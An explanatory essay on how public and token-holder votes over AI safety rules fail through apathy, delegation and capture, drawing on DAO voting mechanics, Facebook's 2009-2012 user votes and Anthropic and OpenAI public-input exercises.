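# How collective votes on AI safety rules fail: apathy, delegation and capture

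## How a collective vote changes the rules of an AI system

An AI safety rule is any constraint on what an AI system, or the company that develops it, may do. The company usually writes and changes these rules itself, but some can be changed by a collective vote. Someone proposes an amendment, a defined group votes on it, and sometimes a fixed period must pass before it takes effect. The usual argument for such votes is that some questions about AI have no technical answer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, would leave the internal design of a model to engineers, but they treat the choice of its values as a normative problem that calls for input from many kinds of people.

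Binding votes on AI safety rules are rare. Allen and colleagues conclude that researchers and companies have explored community control over the values of AI models but have not put it into practice, and they see little commercial reason for a developer to give up control. Much of the evidence on how such votes go wrong therefore comes from votes on other matters, mainly shared money and the terms of online platforms. This evidence applies well to the arithmetic of voting, since a quorum works the same way whatever the question on the ballot. It is a poor guide to enforcement, because a blockchain can automatically execute a vote to move money but not a vote on how a model should behave.

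### Four kinds of rule, and who can change each

An AI safety rule can be a training text, a software limit, a company policy, or a standard or law.

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a model learns to follow in training. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published one in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. During training, the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amending the document does not change a model that has already finished training. A public vote to amend it would therefore affect Claude's answers only after Anthropic trained the model again or changed the instructions that it supplies to the model at the time of use.

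A software limit is a constraint that a program enforces, such as a cap on what an AI agent may spend in a day. If the program runs on the developer's own servers, one of the developer's engineers has to change the cap. The limit can also be written into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can alter it. When the cap is in a smart contract, the result of a vote can change it without anyone's further approval.

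A company policy binds the developer's staff. An important type is the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The company's managers or board usually adopt new versions, so a vote by outsiders is advice unless the company has bound itself to follow the result.

Standards bodies and legislatures set rules from outside the company. Members of a standards body vote to approve a technical standard, and legislators vote to pass a law. These votes change the text of the standard or law, but the AI system changes later, when the developer complies or a regulator or court compels the developer to.

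### One proposal, from submission to effect

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have the most exact voting rules. These groups decide by votes recorded on a blockchain, and software often carries out the result. Most use token-weighted voting, in which each unit of a tradable token counts as one vote. DAOs count tokens rather than people because a blockchain shows only pseudonymous addresses, and one person can open any number of them (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024).

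Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, has a DAO whose token is UNI. Its procedure isn't about AI, but it contains almost every part that matters. Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, an idea is first discussed on a forum for at least seven days. It then goes to a five-day poll, where it needs at least 10 million UNI in favour. Neither stage binds the software. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that such polls are a norm, which a proposer can skip by submitting a proposal directly to the contract.

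The contract enforces a proposal threshold, the voting power needed to put a change to the vote. At Uniswap it is 1 million UNI. Without a threshold, anyone could flood voters with proposals, and only two of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined let anybody propose. A proposal contains a list of actions for the software to perform and a description in ordinary language. The software performs the actions whatever the description says, so Uniswap asks proposers to run their code through a simulation that shows its effects.

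Two days later the contract records how many votes each address holds, and token transfers after that don't affect the vote on this proposal. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the reference manual for contract code that many DAOs use, gives two reasons for the record. Without it, a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second address and vote again. An attacker could also vote with tokens borrowed through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The two-day wait before the record gives both ordinary holders and hostile buyers time to prepare.

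The voting period then opens, and on Uniswap it lasts seven days. In almost all of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, everyone can watch the running count, so a large token holder can wait until the last minutes and vote when nobody has time to respond. OpenZeppelin offers an extension that keeps the vote open longer if it reaches quorum late.

The quorum is the minimum participation needed for a vote to be binding, and contracts count participation differently. Uniswap's *Glossary* defines the quorum as 40 million UNI votes in favour. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* recommends a set-up in which votes in favour and abstentions both count, with a quorum of 4% of all tokens, which it describes as the most common figure. The approval threshold is the share of votes cast that a change needs to pass. This is usually a simple majority, but the lending platform Aave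 requires a lead of 80,000 votes over the opposition.

After a successful vote, anyone can place the proposal in a queue, which starts the mandatory delay, a fixed wait before the proposal takes effect. Developers call this delay a timelock when software enforces it. Uniswap's lasts two days, after which anyone can execute the proposal and change the code. The process takes at least eleven days from submission to effect. Half of the DAOs in the sample of Pahari and colleagues vote on a blockchain in this way. Nine of those 24 DAOs have no mandatory delay, and in the rest it lasts one to three days.

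The delay lets people who dislike the change leave before it takes effect, which on a financial platform means withdrawing their money. This protection would be weaker for an AI safety rule, because the people a model could harm may not be its users and may have nothing to withdraw. The delay also leaves time for a veto holder, a person or council that can cancel an approved change but cannot make one, to act. OpenZeppelin's version of this role, the proposal guardian, can cancel a proposal at any stage. Eleven of the 24 DAOs have a comparable authority. But OpenZeppelin warns in its manual that anyone with the right to cancel can block whatever the voters approve.

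In these contracts, a proposal can change the quorum, the proposal threshold, the voting period and the delay, so someone who wins a single vote can use it to make the next one easier to win.

### Votes that belong to a seat

Boards, committees and parliaments use role-based voting, in which the right to vote belongs to an office or seat. The voter may be a company director, a trustee or a national delegation in a standards body. The stages have close counterparts here. A chair or secretary controls what reaches the agenda, a minimum number of members must attend, a majority or two thirds must agree, and some bodies add a waiting period.

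DAOs also use seats. Many keep their money in a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when a set number of named key holders sign. SuperRare, the DAO of a digital art market, regularly elects its key holders and requires candidates to prove their legal identity. According to Pahari and colleagues, this lets a DAO prosecute a signer who abuses the position.

An outsider cannot buy a director's seat on an exchange, and must instead win the appointment or win over the person who already holds it. But boards are small. On a board of seven, four people decide, and changing two members can reverse the majority. A rule set by token-weighted voting is vulnerable to anyone with enough money, whereas the risk in role-based voting comes from whoever appoints, pays or dismisses the office-holders.

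### Between the vote and the change

The other 24 DAOs in the sample vote off the blockchain, through a website called Snapshot that authenticates voters by their blockchain addresses. Voting there is free, but the result doesn't take effect automatically. In nearly every case a few key holders have to carry it out, and they can refuse. Pahari and colleagues count this as both a risk and a safeguard, since the key holders can also block a proposal that would harm the organisation. A few DAOs replace the key holders with a system of deposits. Anyone may declare the result of a vote and stake money on the declaration, and anyone else may challenge it. A panel of token holders from a different project then settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits the deposit.

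Like a vote to transfer funds from a shared wallet, a vote on a training text depends on other people to carry it out, but the training vote is harder to carry out and check. Allen and colleagues describe the link between vote and code as broken for AI models that run outside a blockchain. A transfer from a shared wallet is one transaction, and everyone can see whether the key holders made it. Training is a long process inside a company, and its outcome is uncertain even when the company sincerely tries to follow the text.

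The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives some idea of the size of the gap between written rules and a model's behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. Training may lag behind the text, and it can also teach a model something that contradicts the text or miss a situation that comes up only in real use.

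In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe tested how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses and used a model to grade the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight clauses by importance and the text had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Adopting an amendment by vote would likewise change the text immediately without changing the model. The test also shows that outsiders could check whether a model follows an amendment, provided that someone writes test cases for it.

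Allen and colleagues sketch one way to make a developer comply with a vote. The developer would place a deposit on a blockchain and lose it if it failed to prove that it had trained the model as the voters decided. This requires a way to prove how a company trained a model, and they judge the existing methods far from adequate for the most advanced systems.

### Apathy, delegation and capture

Voter apathy is the persistent failure of most eligible voters to vote, whether from indifference or for sensible reasons. Voting on a blockchain costs a transaction fee, which is hardest on people with few tokens, and voters who see their side ahead have little reason to pay it. Allen and colleagues expect the technical difficulty of AI questions to keep non-experts from voting, which would leave effective power with a technical minority.

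Whether voter apathy preserves or changes a rule depends on the default outcome of the vote. In most DAOs a proposal fails unless enough people support it, so the existing rule stays in place when few people vote. Two of the DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues, Lido and Frax, also hold votes in which a proposal passes unless enough people object, so a rule can change because few people voted. Both let only selected parties start these votes, since otherwise anyone could wear voters down with one harmful proposal after another.

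Delegation means giving one's vote to a representative, usually with the right to revoke it at any time. It addresses apathy because a holder who never reads a proposal still has some influence through the delegate. In many DAOs, tokens carry no vote until the holder assigns them to an address, which may be the holder's own. Unassigned tokens still count in the total supply that the contract uses to calculate a percentage quorum. Once the contract has recorded the balances for a proposal, a holder who disagrees with the delegate can withdraw the votes for the next proposal but not for that one.

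Capture happens when parties with a private stake in a rule control the procedure for making it. They can gain that control through the votes, the agenda or the execution.

Capturing a system through its votes means buying, borrowing or bribing a majority. Feichtinger and colleagues note that delegates may be cheap to bribe, because they command many votes without owning the tokens and so lose nothing if a bad decision ruins the price, although their public reputation gives them a reason to refuse. A small holder's vote hardly affects the outcome, so it can be rational to sell it for very little. The service Paladin Lending already rents out voting power without the tokens, but the same researchers found too few tokens in it for an attack by that means alone.

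Someone who decides what reaches the ballot doesn't need many votes to influence the outcome. In 13 of the 48 DAOs, only certain trusted members can start a vote, and the other token holders can't put a question on the agenda even if a majority of them want to. Whoever drafts the options has a similar advantage in any committee.

Capture through execution is the power to ignore, delay or reinterpret the result of a vote. Key holders can use this power by declining to sign. The developer of an AI model has it whenever the rule is a text used to train the model, so the party that must put the rule into effect is often the one it is supposed to constrain.

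### What control costs when few people vote

Suppose that a DAO has issued 100 million tokens, which trade at $2 each ($200 million in total). A proposal passes if it wins a simple majority and meets a quorum of 4% of the supply, or 4 million tokens. Only votes in favour count towards the quorum. A company wants to remove a safety limit that the DAO's software enforces. Nobody else supports the change, so the company buys tokens from holders who never vote.

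The company needs more votes than the opposition, and at least 4 million. If holders of 6 million tokens vote against the change, the company can pass it with just over 6 million tokens, which cost about $12 million. The remaining 88 million tokens, worth $176 million, are not voted. If holders of only 3 million tokens vote against, just over 3 million would give the company a majority, but the vote would not be binding. The company would still need 4 million tokens to meet the quorum, at a price of $8 million, and further apathy would not lower that price.

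| Tokens voting against | Condition that binds | Tokens the company needs | Price at $2 each | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Quorum | 4 million | $8 million | 4% |
| 3 million | Quorum | 4 million | $8 million | 4% |
| 6 million | Majority | just over 6 million | about $12 million | 6% |
| 20 million | Majority | just over 20 million | about $40 million | 20% |
| Every token the company does not own | Majority | just over 50 million | about $100 million | 50% |

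The total supply affects the calculation only through the quorum. If the DAO issues another 50 million tokens at the same price to people who never vote, the supply is worth $300 million and the quorum rises to 6 million, but the company still pays about $12 million to beat 6 million opposing votes. The company's cost depends on turnout among opponents, which in real token votes is often low enough for this to matter.

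Small differences in the counting rule also matter. In OpenZeppelin's recommended set-up, abstentions count towards the quorum. If that rule applied here, with 3 million votes against and 1 million abstentions, the company would need just over 3 million tokens, about $6 million, to pass the change. Abstainers would have supplied a quarter of the quorum for a change they did not support.

Feichtinger and colleagues observe that where tokens must be delegated before they can be used to vote, an attacker needs only more tokens than holders have already delegated. If holders in the invented DAO have delegated 15 million tokens, the company can win with just over 15 million of its own, which would cost about $30 million, even if every delegated token is used against it. A holder who has no delegate and hears of the proposal only on the first day of voting cannot vote against it.

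The company's final loss may be much smaller than these outlays, or somewhat larger. Heavy buying would push the price above $2, but the company can sell the tokens afterwards and lose only the trading fees and any fall in their value. If it borrows the tokens against collateral, it also avoids the risk of a fall. Some DAOs try to prevent a quick resale by making holders lock up their tokens before they can vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a 2026 study, found six DAOs that use only a waiting period for the release of tokens, during which the tokens carry no vote, and nine that use only a scheme in which longer commitments earn more votes. A buyer who must keep the tokens for months shares in any damage the vote does to their price.

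Whether the attack is profitable depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In an ordinary DAO that is mostly the treasury, which Feichtinger and colleagues compared with the value of all delegated tokens in 26 organisations. The treasury was quite often worth more, but rarely so once they excluded the DAO's own token, which would probably lose value in an attack. There is no such figure for an AI safety rule, because the gain is whatever the company would make from a model or an agent without the limit. That amount can exceed the value of everything the DAO owns.

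## Facebook's user votes and public input into AI rules

If everybody has one vote, a company cannot buy a majority on an exchange, but it may still get its way because hardly anyone votes. Facebook held three user votes on its own governing documents between 2009 and 2012. Although they concerned privacy and terms of use rather than AI, they are a closer parallel to a vote on an AI constitution than most token votes are, because Facebook wrote the rules, ran the votes and had to carry out the results, as an AI developer would.

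### Three votes in four years

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms to let it keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Users and privacy groups protested (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, *A Democracy called Facebook?*), and the company reversed the change. Later that month Facebook (2009) promised users a vote on a new set of governing documents, chiefly the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, its contract with users. The company still made product decisions itself.

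Under the new procedure, Facebook published a draft and collected comments. If more than 7,000 users posted a "substantive" comment on a proposed change, Facebook had to hold a seven-day vote. According to the clause that Consumer Watchdog quotes in *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote*, the result was binding only if more than 30% of all active registered users took part, and was otherwise advisory. An active user was anyone who had logged in during the previous thirty days.

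When too few Facebook users voted to meet the quorum, the company was free to adopt its own proposal, so users who didn't vote helped the change pass. In most DAOs, a missed quorum leaves the old rule in place.

The first vote, in April 2009, was between the old terms and the new Statement, and Facebook held it without waiting for 7,000 comments. A little over 600,000 people voted, and Computerworld's *Votes are in* put support for the new text at 74.4%. Facebook adopted it although turnout was about a hundredth of what the rule required. Its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the 30% threshold, but it never lowered it.

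Facebook held its second vote in 2012, on changes that included keeping some advertising data for longer than 180 days. The proposal easily drew enough comments to trigger the vote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, counted 10,500 comments on the English version and another 30,000 on the German version, where the campaign group Europe versus Facebook had organised the response (EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012)). Of the 342,632 users who voted from 1 to 8 June, 297,883 wanted to keep the existing rules, but Facebook put the new ones into force within hours of the vote closing (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012)).

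On 21 November 2012, the day before US Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to abolish user votes. The same package would let it share data with affiliated companies such as Instagram and give users new message filters. Elliot Schrage, the company's vice president of communications, reported that 668,872 people voted on the package in December and 589,141 of them preferred the existing rules (Schrage, in *Our Site Governance Vote*). Users could only accept or reject the whole package, so the count does not show how many cared about the right to vote itself.

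| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Majority | Votes needed to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 600,000 | about 200 million | 0.3% | 74% for the new rules | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | about 900 million | 0.04% | 87% for the old rules | 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 88% for the old rules | 318 million |

Facebook's December 2012 vote drew 668,872 votes, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of users had voted. With the figure of 1.06 billion users that Engelmann and colleagues use, the quorum was 318 million, about 475 times the turnout, and the vote fell about 317 million short. If Facebook had had exactly one billion users, the gap would have been about 299 million.

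### Facebook's defence and the charge of theatre

Schrage said Facebook had publicised the December vote widely, by email and in users' news feeds. He also argued that comments had achieved what votes had not, by leading the company to clarify its wording on affiliates. Months earlier, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), he had suggested that regulators now held the company to account, citing a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), he complained that triggering a vote by the number of comments rewarded quantity over quality. He had some grounds for this, because campaigners were asking users to paste a ready-made sentence into the comment page to get past 7,000 comments.

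Before the first vote, the Cambridge computer scientists Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) called the plan "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*. The phrase comes from "security theatre", a name for measures that reassure people without protecting them. The researchers objected that Facebook chose the options on the ballot, could repeat a proposal until users grew tired of voting, and could make "administrative" changes without a vote. They thought only the fear of bad publicity really influenced the company.

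The record mostly supports them. Facebook adopted its own proposal after each of the three votes, including two in which more than 85% of voters opposed it. The new Statement in 2009 did confirm that users owned what they posted, but users had won that by protesting in February, before anyone voted.

### Reading costs and the 30% rule

One explanation for the low turnout is rational ignorance, which means that people do not inform themselves about a decision when the effort outweighs what their own vote is likely to gain them. Suppose that a user values an hour at $10 and getting the better of two sets of terms at $100. An hour of reading is worthwhile only if their vote has more than a one in ten chance of changing the outcome. Among 200 million users, that chance is close to zero. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, it took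 about an hour to work out what the April 2009 vote was about, because the old and new texts overlapped so much.

This explanation only partly fits the last vote. Most users could decide without much study whether they wanted to keep the right to vote, and nearly twice as many people took part as in June, but turnout stayed below 0.1%. One vote is also very unlikely to decide a national election, yet turnout in national elections often exceeds half of the electorate. The small chance of deciding the result cannot by itself explain turnout as low as Facebook's.

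Many users may not have heard about the vote. Engelmann and colleagues used software to group 5,269 comments from the weeks around the vote by topic, and found repeated complaints about not being notified. Some people had found the notification in a spam folder a day after voting closed. People who comment on a governance page are hardly typical users, so these complaints do not show how common the problem was. But Facebook knew how to get people to vote. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections, messages on the site had a significant effect on turnout.

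Better publicity would not have made the December 2012 vote binding, though. A hundred times as many votes would have come to about 67 million, or 6% of users, which was still below the quorum. Facebook's growth had also made the quorum harder to reach each year. Triggering a vote took 7,000 comments regardless of how many users Facebook had, but the quorum was a percentage of users. As Facebook grew, the comments became easier to collect, while the number of votes needed rose more than fivefold.

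The rule also gave people who agreed with the company a reason not to vote. For example, 40% of users might be willing to vote, with 60% of them against a change and 40% for it. If they all vote, the change fails. If the supporters abstain, turnout drops to 24%, the result is not binding and the company can make the change anyway.

It is unclear whether Facebook designed the quorum in February 2009 to be unreachable. Bonneau and colleagues had warned that 30% was unjustified and probably unrealistic, especially as the company would control both the publicity and the definition of an active user. Facebook did honour the first result when it didn't have to, but that was the result it had asked for. By the end of April it knew that turnout had fallen short of the quorum by a factor of 100, yet it kept the same quorum for the two later votes, which went against it.

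The quorum therefore better explains why the votes had no effect, while the amount of reading required and poor notice help explain why so few people voted. These causes also reinforced each other, since people have little reason to spend an hour reading for a vote that cannot bind anyone.

Even a quorum of 0.1% of users would have required about 1.06 million votes in December 2012, more than Facebook received. A quorum of 500,000 votes would have made the result binding, but half a million organised people could then have set the terms for a billion users. Token votes, where turnout is also low, involve the same trade-off.

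### Asking a sample

AI developers that consult the public on their models' rules have avoided this trade-off by recruiting a sample. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the share who agree with a statement will be within about three percentage points of the population's share 95% of the time, whether the population is a million or a billion. Facebook's 668,872 voters selected themselves, so even that many votes are weak evidence of what everyone else wanted.

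In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write an AI constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

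Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a training text could not bring about, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

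To choose among these statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by voting pattern. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement backed by everyone in the first group and 72% of the second scores 0.72. One with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, although the average support is the same. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. A faction therefore cannot use its numbers to pass a rule that the other group dislikes.

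Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question in positive terms where a model might otherwise refuse. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The exercise applied the public's rules to an experimental model and did not oblige Anthropic to adopt them for Claude.

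The researchers openly acknowledge that they also made many choices that shaped the outcome. For example, they set the cut-off so that the public text would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, to make training more likely to succeed and the two models easier to compare. These were sensible reasons, but the choice meant that a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were kept.

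OpenAI went further two years later and used public input to amend its Model Spec, which covers models in public use. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. This removed most of the reading that had put off Facebook's users. It also meant that OpenAI selected the questions and participants never voted on a rule.

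A model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec as its standard. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec, because the ranking model was trained on human preference data, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec.

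Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and reviewers at OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers also weighed risks that no participant had been asked to consider, such as a permissive rule making mass manipulation possible. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

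OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. At the top are OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override and which cover catastrophic risks and physical harm. The public therefore has most influence over default behaviour and least over the limits that protect third parties. One argument for this is that participants who judge single answers cannot see what happens when millions of people use the same permission. But it also means the exercise barely tested public control over safety.

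The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 had more than a dozen outside reviewers, including Harvard Law School professor Jonathan Zittrain. Anthropic also consulted a California judge and a Vatican official. These people gave advice as experts and were not a sample of the public. Zittrain said at a Harvard event that Anthropic had been open about the document not being a constitution "flowing from the governed" (Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026)).

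### Who decides what to adopt

Sampling addresses low turnout by fixing in advance how many people will answer. It also gives them more reason to pay attention, because one person in a thousand has far more influence than one in a billion. Some people still ignore the invitation to take part, but this doesn't lower any published turnout figure.

Consulting a sample of the public does not give the participants power over the rules. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, the organisers chose the participants, framed the questions and turned the answers into rules, and the developer decided what to do with them. Facebook had at least set a turnout at which a vote would bind it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set any such condition, so even a unanimous sample could not have bound them.

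In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make the assembly harder to capture, but its decisions would take effect only if governments agreed to enforce them or the companies complied voluntarily.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months, then serve for two years and choose three AI constitutions. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of them. Using the government's purchasing power avoids a direct legal command about what the constitutions must contain, which would run into the First Amendment's protection of speech, as Frazier notes in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*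 (2026).

Losing government business would cost a developer more than ignoring a survey. But the council would select texts without drafting them, and AI companies could submit their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess the candidates, and experts from government and industry would prepare the training material. A company could still influence the choice by shaping the options. It could also sell the government a model trained on an approved constitution and offer everyone else a different model.

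## Turnout, concentration and delegation in token votes

A blockchain records every vote, the address that cast it and the number of tokens behind it, so researchers can measure participation in token votes exactly. Nearly all the votes they have measured concern money and software at financial platforms, but token holders would find a change to an AI model's limits no easier to judge.

### How few tokens vote

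In *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023) counted votes at three large decentralised finance (DeFi) platforms, which use smart contracts to provide services such as lending and currency exchange. They measured turnout as the share of circulating tokens used to vote.

| Platform | Proposals | Average turnout | Highest turnout | Proposals that passed with a 99% majority |
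|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 109 | 3.67% | 23.53% | 76.1% |
| Compound | 134 | 11.21% | 25.97% | 61.7% |
| Uniswap | 24 | 6.41% | 11.93% | 66.7% |

Fewer people voted when Ethereum's transaction fees were high. This is only a correlation, but Dotan and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit a harmful proposal when high fees make it more expensive to vote against.

The near-unanimous results are weak evidence that holders agreed with the proposals. Forum discussion removes some unpopular ideas before they reach a ballot, and a small holder who expects to lose has little reason to pay a fee to vote against. At Aave, holders typically voted with fewer than 500,000 of about 14 million tokens, and the views of those who didn't vote are unknown.

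Low turnout also multiplies the weight of each vote cast. With turnout at Uniswap's average of 6.41%, an address holding 2% of the circulating tokens casts 31% of the votes, and two such addresses can outvote everyone else combined. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that DAOs have lower participation and more concentrated voting power than traditional companies. Large voters, called "blockvoters" in the paper, controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions.

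### The ten largest holders

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* provides the broadest evidence on who holds the votes, covering 48 DAOs. The researchers started with the DAOs that had the largest treasuries in May 2024 and kept those that ran on Ethereum, let anyone acquire voting tokens and had held a vote in the previous six months. They then read each DAO's contract code and documentation and recorded its token balances as of 1 September 2025.

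In 39 of the 48 DAOs sampled, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. The sample consists of rich and active organisations, so the proportion may be different among all DAOs. Ten addresses are also not necessarily ten people. One investor can spread tokens over many addresses, which hides concentration, while an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at a single address, which exaggerates it. Ten holders who together have a majority may also disagree. However, studies of votes actually cast also find concentration. One study cited by the researchers found that, on average, as few as three voters controlled the majority of votes cast at Compound.

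Most of the other tokens cannot be used to vote. In 36 of the 48 DAOs, holders must register an address before voting with it, and on average only 21% of outstanding tokens have been registered. Outstanding tokens exclude those in the DAO's treasury and those under a vesting schedule, which withholds tokens from staff or investors until they have earned them. Only four of the 36 DAOs have more than half of their outstanding tokens registered, and two of those four register them automatically.

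Two DAOs that check voters' identities have very different registration rates. Goldfinch lets anyone hold its token but requires an identity check before voting, and only 0.43% of its tokens are registered. Nexus Mutual requires the check before anyone can own its token, and 72% are registered. Replacing token-weighted voting with one vote per person requires such a check, and the difference between the two DAOs suggests that people will accept one to obtain something valuable but seldom just to vote.

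Some apparent apathy results from where people keep their tokens. Many unregistered tokens are on exchanges or in lending contracts. Centralised exchanges hold more than 10% of outstanding tokens on average, and the smart contracts of lending platforms and decentralised exchanges hold another 3.5%. In 14 of the DAOs that require registration, more tokens are held in these places than are registered to vote. Many of the contracts have no function for registering tokens, so owners who lend tokens through them also give up their votes.

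Letting exchanges vote on behalf of their customers would raise turnout but could make concentration much worse. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, it withdrew because of a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Lido has no registration step, and Binance is the largest holder of Lido's token. According to the study, Binance could guarantee the outcome of any vote there. The researchers would rather have exchanges divide their votes among customers according to their holdings, as some stockbrokers now let clients vote their shares.

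Some registered votes belong to insiders. A company doesn't vote the shares it holds in itself, and employees normally can't vote shares they have yet to earn. But ENS, which runs a naming service for blockchain addresses, has allowed tokens from its own treasury to be registered for voting, and five other DAOs have done the same with unvested tokens. At Shutter, one of the five, registered tokens amount to 23.1% of the supply, although only 21.2% is outstanding. In another 19 DAOs, the code doesn't limit how many new tokens the organisation can create, so existing holders can lose voting power without selling any tokens.

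### How delegation moves votes

DAOs offer delegation because most holders lack both the time and the knowledge to judge frequent, technical proposals. A would-be delegate usually publishes a statement of views, and holders who agree with it send a transaction that assigns their votes to the delegate's address. The contract then adds those votes to the delegate's total on every later proposal.

Suppose that 1,000 people hold 1,000 tokens each and that 50 of them vote regularly. Turnout is 5%, and any three voters together cast 6% of the votes. If 600 of the others each choose one of three well-known delegates, turnout rises to 65%, although those 600 still don't vote on the questions themselves. The three delegates now cast 600,000 of the 650,000 votes, or 92%, and two of them can probably decide every question together.

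The effect in real DAOs is smaller and varies considerably. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* compared the ten largest delegates in each DAO with the ten largest direct voters. In a fifth of the DAOs, the delegates' combined share of voting power was more than five percentage points higher. The widest gap was 19.5 points, at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The gap was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, because their token holders often do not delegate.

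In theory, delegation could instead spread power, if large holders who never vote delegated to a variety of people. One obstacle is that an address can normally name only one delegate. In the sample, only the 0x Protocol lets an address divide its votes among several delegates, and it is also the only DAO where delegated power was less concentrated than direct power. One case cannot establish that dividing votes caused this, but the one-delegate rule would be easy to change.

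### Why holders leave delegations in place

Holders can usually withdraw a delegation, but rational ignorance discourages them from checking on delegates as well as from voting. A holder who resumed reading proposals and moved their 100 tokens would hardly affect a delegate with a million. Delegates can therefore often keep using delegations long after the holders have lost interest.

Some evidence suggests that token holders pay attention to how delegates vote. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, studied two years of votes at MakerDAO, a lending platform, starting in October 2021. They counted a delegate's vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the price of the platform's token, MKR, or opposed one that significantly lowered it. Delegates who voted correctly more often attracted more tokens over the following month. When correctness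 was one standard deviation higher, delegated tokens grew 1.5 percentage points faster, 75% above the average growth rate.

This finding is based on tokens rather than people, so a few attentive large holders could produce it even if thousands of small delegations were idle. MakerDAO also limited idle delegations by making delegation contracts expire after a year, after which delegates who wanted to continue had to attract the votes again.

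Fan and colleagues also found that delegates with larger holdings of MKR voted correctly more often, while those who held tokens with conflicting interests did worse. Unlike a fund manager who votes clients' shares, a delegate has no legal duty to act in the holders' interest. Token price would be a poor test of votes on an AI safety rule, because loosening a limit might raise the price while harming people who own no tokens. A delegate who voted to loosen it would then be counted as having voted correctly.

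MakerDAO paid delegates who disclosed their identity and conflicts of interest, and it paid small delegates more per token. Monthly pay rose in proportion to the square root of the delegate's tokens, up to a maximum of $12,000 at 10,000 tokens. A delegate with 2,500 tokens could earn $6,000, half as much as one with 10,000. MakerDAO reduced the payment if the delegate missed votes or failed to explain them. Without the identity requirement, a delegate with 10,000 tokens could have posed as four people with 2,500 each and collected $24,000.

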